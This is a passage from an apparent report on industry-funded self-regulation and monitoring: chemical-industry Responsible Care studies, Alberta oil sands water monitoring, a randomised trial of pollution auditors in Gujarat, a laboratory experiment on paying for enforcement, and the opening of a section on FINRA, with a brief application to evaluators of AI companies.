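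The evidence for the second half of this explanation is better than for the first. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 polluted more than comparable non-members, as the theory predicts. But so did the companies that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean members were leaving to avoid association with dirty ones. Most members had also joined the association as a lobbying group before the code existed, and accepted the code to stay in. A later count put the number of member firms in the industry at 126 in 1988 and 142 in 2001. The members' high pollution in 1990 may therefore reflect which companies want a lobbyist more than which want a safety credential.

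The lack of sanctions better explains why members did not then improve faster. King and Lenox add that companies formed the programme to protect their reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. Barnett and King's share-price data support this, because the harm to rivals faded in the same years that members failed to cut pollution faster than non-members.

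### More pollution but fewer accidents

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. They looked for factors that influence a company's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join. If it joined, its Louisiana plant would also become a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If pollution then changed at plants like the one in Louisiana, membership would be a plausible cause. They also used whether a company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

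An early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, plants owned by Responsible Care members released about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants. Adjusting for which companies joined reduced the gap to 3 to 5%, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

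The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and pollution per unit of plant size by 15.1%. For comparison, pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year. The 15.1% figure lies outside the range in the earlier version, so the size of the increase depends on the sample and method. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, which agrees with King and Lenox.

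Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's other study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, reached a more favourable result. It covered 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, but the researchers estimated that members' plants would have had many more without the programme.

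| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, estimated without the programme | Members, estimated with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Those involving process safety or breaches related to the code | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

On these estimates, membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. To adjust for which companies joined, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of each company's toxic releases that federal law already required it to control. A company already required to cut most of its pollution gave up less by promising to do so. The method assumes that this share affects accidents only through membership. That is plausible because cleaning exhaust gases and guarding machinery are different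 jobs under different regulators. However, a company that has to maintain new control equipment might also take better care of the rest of the plant.

There are stronger reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The estimates imply that, without the programme, members' plants would have been almost four times as dangerous as non-members'. The estimated accident rate without the programme is also higher in the table's second row than in its first, which is impossible because the second row counts a subset of the accidents in the first. The main results are significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate.

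If membership did reduce accidents and not pollution, the most likely explanation is the one Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give, that accidents and pollution cost companies different amounts. A serious accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and closer attention from managers can prevent some accidents cheaply. Workers also want to avoid being hurt. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and the company may gain little if the release is legal. Accident prevention therefore resembles the first precaution in the five-firm example, and cutting pollution resembles the second.

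Alternatively, the safety benefit may have been real but temporary. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme helped most in its early years, or that non-members caught up. A federal process safety rule that took effect in 1992 may have helped them do so, since it applied to members and non-members alike.

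All of these studies compare members with non-members, so they would miss any improvement that Responsible Care brought about in both groups. Under the code, members were supposed to check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, and some of those companies were probably outside the programme. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined. But the government began publishing figures on plants' toxic releases at about the same time, which could also have led both groups to improve. Nobody assigned companies to the programme at random, as researchers later did with auditors of Indian factories, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

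### Certification from 2005

The association first tried a voluntary review, introduced in 1996, in which people from other companies examined a member's management at its headquarters and plants. The reviewers did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, and companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. That June the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. Members had to obtain their first certificates between 2005 and the end of 2007 and renew them every three years.

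King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, says the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings but then responded constructively. It added outside verification, changed the programme's leadership, and designed a system for helping and disciplining companies that fell short.

A member hires and pays an accredited auditing firm, which visits its headquarters and some of its plants. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors check whether the company has a working system for setting goals and reviewing its progress. They do not require a particular level of emissions, so a plant that pollutes more than its competitors can pass if its procedures are in order. A company that fails is normally expected to correct the faults and show the auditor that it has done so. The final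 penalty is still loss of membership. Members can also choose a certificate that combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A company that loses this certificate could also lose customers who require it.

Two studies tested the effect of certification by comparing how members' and non-members' plants changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

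The accident result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It had 10,315 observations, roughly one per plant per year. If accidents were as common as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, the study would have included only about 130 of them, divided between members and non-members and between the years before and after certification. Emissions are easier to study because every plant in the database reports them every year.

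King was more optimistic, citing research from 2005 suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research appeared in the year certification became compulsory, so it could not have measured the effect of the new audits. The later studies are a better test of certification as the association designed it, though they cannot show what would have happened if auditors had measured the plants' pollution.

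## Industry-funded monitoring stations in Alberta's oil sands

From 1997, oil companies in the Canadian province of Alberta paid for direct measurements of the rivers and lakes around their mines, whereas the chemical companies paid auditors to check procedures. The Alberta programme could not set pollution limits or punish anyone, so it was only useful if its measurements could reveal pollution. By 2011, its own expert reviewers had concluded that the measurements could not do this.

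Oil sands are a mixture of sand, water and bitumen, a heavy oil. Companies mine them near Fort McMurray, wash out the bitumen with hot water, and process it into crude oil in plants called upgraders. The Athabasca River flows north past the mines to Fort Chipewyan, where some residents blame the industry for higher-than-expected cancer rates. The river also cuts through bitumen deposits, so some oil would enter the water even without mining. Pollution downstream could come from these deposits or from any of several companies, and it takes careful sampling to identify the source.

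### The Regional Aquatics Monitoring Program

Suncor, Syncrude and Shell started the Regional Aquatics Monitoring Program (RAMP) in 1997. According to RAMP's first annual report, they wanted to identify the combined effects of several projects and to meet regulators' monitoring requirements at a reasonable cost. Provincial approvals required each operator to monitor its effects on water. A company could do this alone, but most joined RAMP, as its past chair told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). Free-riding was therefore a minor problem, because a company that stayed out still had to pay for its own monitoring.

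The steering committee included oil companies, other local industries, First Nations (Indigenous communities), and the provincial and federal governments. Federal scientists also sat on the technical committee and helped design the programme. Consultants did the sampling, and the steering committee decided whether to keep them. Hatfield Consultants' *Hatfield awarded extension of oil sands aquatic monitoring program* (2005) announced that the committee had unanimously extended the firm's contract after reviewing its performance. The companies paid the consultants jointly, as factories paid auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India. No single company could therefore dismiss the consultants over an unwelcome result, but all the companies stood to gain from good news about the river.

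RAMP sampled water at 45 sites at least once a year and sediment at 28. It also tested 50 lakes especially sensitive to acid, counted the small animals living on riverbeds, and in 2007 caught about 3,500 fish to weigh and measure. The Alberta Wilderness Association (2008), a conservation group, said that the public could read annual reports but only members could see the raw data. It also complained that public monitoring of the region's water had meanwhile collapsed, which left outsiders with little else to check.

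RAMP's published results were reassuring. Its *2004 Community Report* said that conditions in one river basin were within the range of natural variability, and that studies of several small lakes and streams near the mines generally did not suggest any effect from the industry. The past chair later showed members of Parliament ten years of results in which levels of selected pollutants stayed below official guidelines and differed little between sites upstream and downstream of the mines.

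### Independent samples of snow and water

In 2008 a group that included Erin Kelly and David Schindler of the University of Alberta took its own samples for *Oil sands development contributes polycyclic aromatic compounds to the Athabasca River* (Kelly, Short and colleagues, 2009). The group studied polycyclic aromatic compounds, a family of chemicals found in bitumen and soot, some of which harm fish embryos. They collected snow from 31 sites to measure the pollution that had settled from the air over the winter. In winter and again in summer, they also left plastic strips in the water for about 30 days to absorb dissolved pollutants.

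The researchers estimated that 11,400 tonnes of particles fell within 50 km of the Suncor and Syncrude upgraders in about four months. The companies' figures averaged about 6,000 tonnes a year. Dust from the mines might explain some of the difference, and the estimate may be too high because the researchers assumed that particles fell equally in every direction. But snow from the site nearest the upgraders left an oil slick when it melted, so bitumen was almost certainly reaching the ground.

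To separate the effects of mining from those of natural erosion, the researchers chose three sites on each of several tributaries: one upstream of the bitumen deposits, one among the deposits but upstream of the mines, and one at the river mouth, downstream of the mines. They also used satellite images to identify which areas companies had developed since 2006.

| Dissolved polycyclic aromatic compounds, average in micrograms per litre | Winter | Summer |
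|---|---|---|
| Tributaries, upstream sites | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Tributaries, river mouths | 0.023 | 0.202 |
| Middle and mouth sites with little or no new development | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Middle and mouth sites with more new development | 0.027 | 0.197 |

On tributaries where almost all the development was near the mouth, concentrations did not rise significantly between the first site and the second. This suggests that natural bitumen was not the main source, but there were few such rivers, so the test could have missed a modest natural increase. The comparison in the last two rows is stronger evidence. In summer, concentrations were eight times higher where companies had recently cleared land or expanded their mines. Earlier experiments had found harm to fish embryos at 0.4 micrograms per litre, and the concentration at one river mouth reached 0.68. The dissolved compounds did not persist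 as far as Fort Chipewyan in the seasons the group sampled.

Kelly, Schindler and colleagues (2010), in *Oil sands development contributes elements toxic at low concentrations*, then reported on 13 toxic elements, including mercury, lead and arsenic. Average amounts attached to particles in snow were up to 30 times higher near development than at remote sites. In summer, concentrations of seven of the elements in the Athabasca were significantly higher near the mines than upstream, by up to four times. Seven elements, not all the same ones, exceeded Canadian or Albertan guidelines for protecting aquatic life in some samples of melted snow or water.

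These findings contradicted RAMP's view that the contamination was natural. The programme had collected snow for years to measure its water content, but had not reported the pollutants in it. The independent researchers were not entirely neutral either. Two charitable foundations paid for the 2009 study, and one author worked for Oceana, a conservation group. But the researchers published their methods and results in enough detail for others to challenge them.

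Later research supports some of RAMP's reassurances about harm. *A critical review of the ecological status of lakes and rivers* cites measurements of dissolved metals up to a thousand times below American guidelines for aquatic life. It also links many of the high readings from 2012 to 2015 with sediment stirred up by fast-flowing water. Metals bound in stable minerals threaten fish less than dissolved metals do, so a high total can overstate the risk. Hall, Wolfe and colleagues (2012), in *Has Alberta Oil Sands Development Altered Delivery of Polycyclic Aromatic Compounds*, still considered it very difficult to separate natural from industrial sources in the river delta 200 km to the north. The evidence that the industry added pollution near its plants is much stronger than the evidence that it endangered people far downstream.

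### Why RAMP could miss pollution

RAMP had received a warning in 2004 from a review that its own steering committee commissioned. In *Oil Sands Regional Aquatic Monitoring Program (RAMP) Scientific Peer Review*, Ayles, Dubé and Rosenberg (2004) praised the companies for their vision and financial contribution, but reported a serious lack of scientific leadership, no overall regional plan and significant weaknesses in statistical design. RAMP had changed its study area and design every year as the industry grew, and had adopted some sampling methods that it later dropped. Changes in method make it hard to tell whether a difference between two readings reflects a change in the river.

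In 2010, RAMP commissioned another review from nine scientists. According to Main (2011), in *2010 Regional Aquatics Monitoring Program (RAMP) Scientific Review*, they concluded that the programme could not reliably detect changes or identify their sources, and was not addressing all the right questions. They also found that it had fully met only one of its nine objectives, which was to hold periodic scientific reviews.

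One of the main problems was low statistical power, which means a low chance of detecting a real change. Suppose a survey has a 20% chance of detecting a doubling of some pollutant in a river, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It will find no significant change 80% of the time if the pollutant has doubled and 95% of the time if it hasn't, so a finding of "no change" is very weak evidence that the pollutant hasn't doubled.

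The independent studies also had this weakness in places. In winter, Kelly and Schindler's group found some metals just downstream of the mines at up to eight times their upstream concentrations, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers stated that their statistical power was low, so readers knew not to treat the result as evidence that there was no pollution.

RAMP's past chair had claimed that its surveys of riverbed animals had strong statistical power because staff took ten samples at each site. Ten samples from one site describe that site well, but they don't show how much undisturbed rivers differ from one another or from year to year. To measure that, RAMP needed more unpolluted comparison sites, and it was losing them as the mines spread. The reviewers also thought that its analysis exaggerated natural variation in some parts of the programme by mixing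 differences between places with differences over time. That would make the effects of pollution harder to detect.

RAMP could reasonably defend itself on some points. Government scientists had helped design the programme, it published reports every year, and it had twice invited outsiders to criticise it. In its reply to the second review, RAMP argued that its data had helped improve understanding of the region. It promised to act on the recommendations, but said a full response would have to wait for government reviews then under way.

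There is no good evidence that the companies suppressed a damaging result. A weak survey could produce reassuring results without suppression, even if everyone involved was honest. The 2004 reviewers recommended an independent scientific leader, and the 2011 reviewers were still asking for outside scientists to redesign and oversee the programme. RAMP could commission reviews and then decide for itself how much to change. The governments on its committees share the blame, because they had the authority to demand better monitoring and for years did not use it.

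### Governments take over the design

Kelly and Schindler's findings attracted national attention, and in September 2010 Canada's environment minister asked a panel whether the region had a world-class monitoring system. The panel's former chair told Parliament that the region did not, according to openparliament.ca (2011). The Pembina Institute's *Developing an environmental monitoring system for Alberta* recommended disbanding RAMP. Pembina, an environmental group, had taken part in RAMP but left before the 2004 review came out.

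The federal and Alberta governments designed a joint programme that began in 2012 and took over RAMP's role. The companies kept paying, and under a 2013 regulation Alberta can collect up to $50 million (Canadian) a year from them. Because the charge is compulsory, a company can't withdraw its money if it dislikes the results. Government scientists now publish in academic journals. For example, *Dissolved polycyclic aromatic compounds in Canada's Athabasca River* (Lévesque, Roy and colleagues, 2023) reported measurements from 2013 to 2019 of the same type of pollutants that Kelly's group had studied.

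Alberta was less sure who should run the monitoring. In 2014 the province set up a separate agency to do it, but abolished the agency two years later and returned the work to the environment ministry. Supporters wanted monitoring kept separate from a government that also promoted the industry. Critics thought that monitoring was a core duty of government and that a separate agency duplicated work.

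An oversight committee of federal, provincial, industry and Indigenous representatives now governs the joint programme. It looks a lot like RAMP's steering committee and again gives companies some influence over the monitoring. Technical committees draft the yearly work plans and report to a committee that combines scientific and Indigenous knowledge. First Nations had seats at RAMP too, but people in Fort Chipewyan told visiting members of Parliament that they were concerned about how it involved them. Communities now also do some of the monitoring themselves. The Government of Alberta's *Oil Sands Monitoring Program* lists one annual work plan that set aside $9 million for such projects, many with budgets of $75,000 or $150,000.

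The yearly ceiling is now the main point of dispute. It has not risen since 2013, although Canadian prices have gone up by about a third. At the 2008 output of 1.3 million barrels a day, $50 million a year would cost about 10 cents a barrel. Output has since more than doubled, so the cost is now less than half that. The Fitzhugh's *Alberta won't increase oil sands monitoring funds to keep pace with industry* reports that the programme had a budget of $54.5 million for 2025 and received requests for about $76 million of work. Its Indigenous representatives warned in a letter that the shortfall could compromise monitoring. Some of those requests may not have deserved funding, but a fixed ceiling will gradually weaken the programme even if the companies have no say in where the stations go.

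In 2018 Alberta's auditor general found the oil sands monitoring programme's annual report incomplete, unclear and late. The office's *Reporting on Oil Sands Monitoring* (2026) concluded that the programme had since fixed these faults. But the 2026 audit covered governance and reporting, and did not test whether the stations could detect pollution. The programme published a report on the condition of the region's surface water in December 2025, but has not announced dates for similar reports on air, groundwater, wetlands and biodiversity, according to Play 103.7, a local radio station.

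### The air-monitoring association

The Wood Buffalo Environmental Association (WBEA) monitors air quality and the effects of air pollution on land in the same region. It too began with industry money and a mixed membership, but it kept more of its critics' trust. WBEA's *Wood Buffalo Environmental Association Response To "A Foundation For The Future"* (2011) still listed the Pembina Institute as a member, years after Pembina had quit RAMP.

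Neither the association nor anyone else was tracking oil compounds as they moved from the air into water. In 2009 Kelly and colleagues could find no detailed monitoring of the compounds that fell in snow and rain. The nine scientists who reviewed RAMP recommended combining the region's air, water and groundwater monitoring to close gaps like this.

Since the reform, the association has continued as a contractor to the Alberta government, working under annual plans that the joint programme approves. One of its two current plans covers pollution that falls from the air (WBEA, 2026). On 28 April 2025, about four weeks into its financial year, the association learned that the programme had cut its budget and changed its work. A public funder can therefore disrupt monitoring too. The association still runs air stations with money from oil companies, but it no longer makes the final decision about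 what to measure.

### From measurement to enforcement

Neither RAMP nor the air association could fine a company or order it to stop polluting. Alberta's regulators can change the conditions of a mine's approval, order a clean-up, prosecute or refuse an expansion. To do any of these, they need to know whether pollution has risen and which operation probably caused it.

Kelly and Schindler found that levels of oil compounds in the tributaries depended much more on recent clearing and mining than on older development. A regulator with this data could require erosion barriers before a company clears new land, and keep a station downstream to check that they work. It could also check for high concentrations in spring, when melting snow releases the pollution that built up over the winter and many of the river's fish are spawning.

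Companies had to predict their environmental effects before a mine could open, and RAMP was supposed to collect the data to test those predictions. The 2004 reviewers asked it to begin by compiling the predictions. By 2011 it had listed what the companies proposed to measure, but nobody had checked whether their predictions were accurate. Both groups of reviewers also wanted the programme to decide in advance how large a change would count as an effect, and what would happen if its stations found one. Without an agreed threshold, a company can respond to each bad reading by asking for another year of data.

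## Experiments on who pays the monitor

Nobody could rerun the oil companies' river monitoring in Alberta with a different funder to see whether it would have detected more pollution. Researchers in Gujarat, a state in western India, ran a similar test with factories. They randomly assigned some plants to keep hiring their own pollution auditors and others to accept auditors they neither chose nor paid. Another team used students in a computer laboratory to study whether members of a group will pay for an enforcer at all, and then obey it.

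### Gujarat's ordinary audits

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a research charity that supported the experiment. In response, the High Court ordered yearly audits of plants that could pollute heavily, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

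Each plant hired and paid an audit firm of its choice. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar an auditor who filed false readings. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

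*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking them. Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never used them. The court refused in 2010 and told the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives of the office," as Pande (2016) recounts in a teaching case.

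### The new rules

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed a private audit. Most of them were textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors, and the other 233 came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
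3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants did not pay into it. The trial therefore tested what happens when a plant stops paying its own auditor, but not whether an industry would agree to fund such a pool.

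Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. The regulator did not see these results and nobody used them to set an auditor's pay, so they show how accurate the ordinary audits were.

### Readings just below the limit

The table compares the auditors' readings with the engineers'. Duflo and colleagues give the particulate figures directly, and the figures for all pollutants follow from their statistical estimates.

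| Share of readings | Old rules, auditors | Old rules, engineers | New rules, auditors | New rules, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates, between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old rules, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Auditors under the old rules also put pollution an average of 0.30 standard deviations below the engineers' figure, and the new rules removed roughly two-thirds of that gap.

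The concentration of auditors' readings just below the limit is a sign that they made numbers up, because an auditor who invents a reading wants it to be legal but not so low that it attracts attention. Honest readings could also bunch there if plants aimed to emit just under the limit to spend as little as possible on filters, or if the industry had persuaded the government to set the limit just above what most plants emit. In either case, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too, but they were widely spread, and 59% of the engineers' particulate readings were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors'.

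The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit even for some clean plants, because this was cheaper than measuring their pollution. If so, the old system was also bad for plants that had invested in controlling their pollution, since their reports looked much like everyone else's.

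Some of the gap under the old rules may have arisen even when auditors reported honestly. They arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day, while the engineers came without warning. But plants under the new rules also knew when their auditor was coming and had at least as much reason to prepare, so advance notice can't explain why the gap was so much smaller there.

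The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so the rules did not just attract better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it directly.

### What happened to the pollution

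About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at nearly all the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The four economists belong to the research network J-PAL, whose *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the overall reduction at 28%.

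The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which stayed above the limit. Water pollution is commonly measured by how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, this averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would still leave the average plant far above the limit.

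Only the dirtiest plants responded, probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties on plants slightly over the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of its actions were threats to close the plant or orders to cut off its power. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, more than 70% were.

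Because so much of the change came from a few plants, the average change is sensitive to extreme readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because the plants with those readings had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

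### Which change mattered?

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. All the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements together, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still offer a bribe if nobody checks the auditor's work. When plants can choose, lenient auditors will still attract customers even if someone checks their work. Higher pay without checks gives auditors more money for the same invented numbers.

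Two findings suggest that checking the auditors' work was an important part of the reform, though neither comes from random assignment. Under the new rules, the pollution that auditors reported drifted down during the first year, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Something else could have caused this, but no similar jump appeared under the old rules. If the bonus caused the jump, auditors had still been understating pollution even though the plants neither chose nor paid them. Also, at plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately when the engineers had recently checked one of their clients in that group.

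### Gujarat adopts half of it

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's consent, which took three more years. Since 2015 the regulator's software has assigned auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. Published accounts differ on whether the fees go into a central pool. Grantome, which reproduces summaries of research grants, describes "central payment" of all the audits, while 3ie mentions only a fee set in advance. A fixed fee prevents a plant from paying more for a favorable report, but without a pool the plant still pays its auditor directly.

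Officials had not introduced the repeat measurements by 2019. Instead, they read the auditors' reports in the office, which is a poor way to detect plausible invented numbers. The regulator gave 3ie no reason, but 3ie suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have been the obstacle.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined 26 of the audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 review of air pollution in Gujarat, reports that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the regulator's inspections and from automatic monitors. The chapter does not state how large the differences were or whether the auditors' figures were too low, and readings from different days can differ without anyone falsifying them. The 26 plants also included power stations and refineries, whereas the trial covered small factories.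 The mismatches are therefore a reason to introduce repeat measurements, but they do not prove that false reporting had returned.

The regulator might have struggled to use better information anyway. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of permits it had issued under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts.

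Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered copying Gujarat but did not. In August 2025 the national government issued nationwide rules for environmental audits. A designated agency will certify and oversee the auditors, who will be assigned at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service candidates. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that the rules leave gaps in transparency and jurisdiction that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

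### Paying for an enforcer in the laboratory

In Gujarat, a court had already ordered the audits and a regulator could punish the plants, but an industry that sets up its own monitoring body has to persuade firms to join, pay and comply. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment on this problem with 160 students in groups of ten, reported in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*.

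Each player started a round with 8 experimental dollars and could produce one unit of an unnamed product. A unit cost its producer 7 and paid 3 to every player in the group, including the producer. A player who produced alone would lose 4, but if all ten produced, each would finish with 31. The players faced the same problem as the firms in the five-firm example, with different numbers.

Players could join an agreement to produce, which took effect only if enough of them joined. In the simplest version, members produced automatically. With three members, each gained 9 from their joint production and paid 7, so three was the smallest group that benefited its members. In theory, exactly three players should join, because a member of any larger agreement could leave without ending it.

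In another version, members could break their promise. Each member had an 80% chance of being checked by an enforcer, who fined cheats 6. The expected fine of 4.8 exceeded the 4 a member saved by cheating, so a player who cared only about average earnings would comply. Each member's share of the enforcement cost was 8.08, which the researchers subtracted from the payoffs in advance instead of collecting it. This brought a member's total cost of producing to 15.08. Five members would gain only 15 each, so the agreement needed six.

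This leads to the odd prediction that a group will cooperate more if it has to pay for its own enforcement. The fee makes small agreements unprofitable, so a larger one has to form, and the group should produce six units instead of three.

McEvoy and colleagues ran two more versions to find out what caused the results. In one, members produced automatically at a cost of 15.08, so they faced the same expense as in the version with enforcement but could not cheat. In the other, members paid for enforcement and the agreement took effect only if all ten joined. Each version ran for 52 group rounds.

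| Version | Members required | Agreements formed | Average members when formed | Members who complied | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic compliance, low cost | 3 | 96% | 4.3 | – | 4.1 |
| Paid enforcement | 6 | 54% | 6.7 | 68% | 2.5 |
| Automatic compliance, high cost | 6 | 62% | 6.2 | – | 3.8 |
| Paid enforcement, everyone must join | 10 | 88% | 10 | 71% | 6.3 |

Agreements with paid enforcement were larger when they formed, as the theory predicts, but the rules guaranteed this by requiring at least six players to form one. Groups produced 2.5 units on average, far below the predicted 6 and also below the 4.1 produced when enforcement was free. When an agreement formed, members who kept their promise earned 7.67 on average, slightly less than the 8 they would have had without one.

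About 60% of the shortfall from 6 units also appeared in the high-cost version, where nobody could cheat. Agreements formed only 62% of the time in that version, probably because staying out was attractive. When six players produce, each member ends up with about 11 and each outsider with 26. With three producers in the low-cost version, the figures are 10 and 17. Players may also have resented making outsiders rich. When everyone had to join, nobody could profit by staying out, and agreements formed in 46 of the 52 rounds.

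Cheating explains the rest of the shortfall. Almost a third of members broke their promise although the expected fine was larger than the gain, which McEvoy and colleagues call a puzzle. But a cheat lost only 0.8 on average, and players had to work out the expected fine themselves from the fine and the chance of a check. A player who enjoyed a gamble, or who guessed instead of calculating, could easily choose to cheat. This evidence suggests that a monitoring body should set its penalties well above the level where the expected fine equals the gain from cheating.

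### Applying the results to a dozen large firms

Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms and hundreds of plants, so an auditor who did one plant a favour was unlikely to be assigned to it again. If four qualified evaluators shared twelve large companies, each evaluator would be assigned to a given company about one year in four, and the evaluators' staff might hope to work there later. Random assignment and payment from a common pool, which some plans for AI assessments also include, would still stop a company from dismissing an evaluator over a bad report, but they would do less to stop the evaluator from wanting to please the company.

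Changing evaluators often would also be expensive, because an evaluator may need months to understand a complex company, whereas an engineer can measure waste water without knowing much about the factory. Duflo and colleagues accept this point and suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. Repeat checks are also harder than comparing two laboratories' measurements of the same pollutant, because two experts can honestly disagree about whether a company's management is careful enough.

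Political influence is a bigger obstacle. About one in ten of the Gujarat plants had lost its power or water supply at least once in the year before the trial, so an honest report could lead to a real penalty. But a government that depends on a large company for jobs, tax or technology may hesitate to shut it down. If so, better auditing would produce accurate reports but little change in behaviour, much as it did at the Gujarat plants that were only slightly over the limit. Large companies can also lobby over the limit itself, which was fixed in the trial.

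The laboratory groups were closer in size to an industry of a dozen firms, but some conditions made agreement harder. Players could not talk, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or punish a cheat later. The enforcer's fee was also larger than the cost of the precaution, whereas INPO's dues are small compared with what a utility spends on running a reactor safely. Firms that meet regularly and employ people to calculate their risks would probably form agreements more often than the students did.

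In other ways the students faced an easier task than companies would. The checks were always accurate, so no member could gain by choosing a lenient inspector. The players were also identical and could not change the terms. When everyone had to join, a single refusal cancelled the agreement for that round, which happened in 6 of the 52 rounds. A large company with the same power to block an agreement could demand weaker rules in return for joining.

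## FINRA: an industry body supervised by government

An American firm that trades securities with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so it cannot stay out and profit from those who join, as players in the laboratory could. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for its members, examines them and can expel them. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which means that the industry runs it and pays for it. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, can reject its rules and overturn its penalties.

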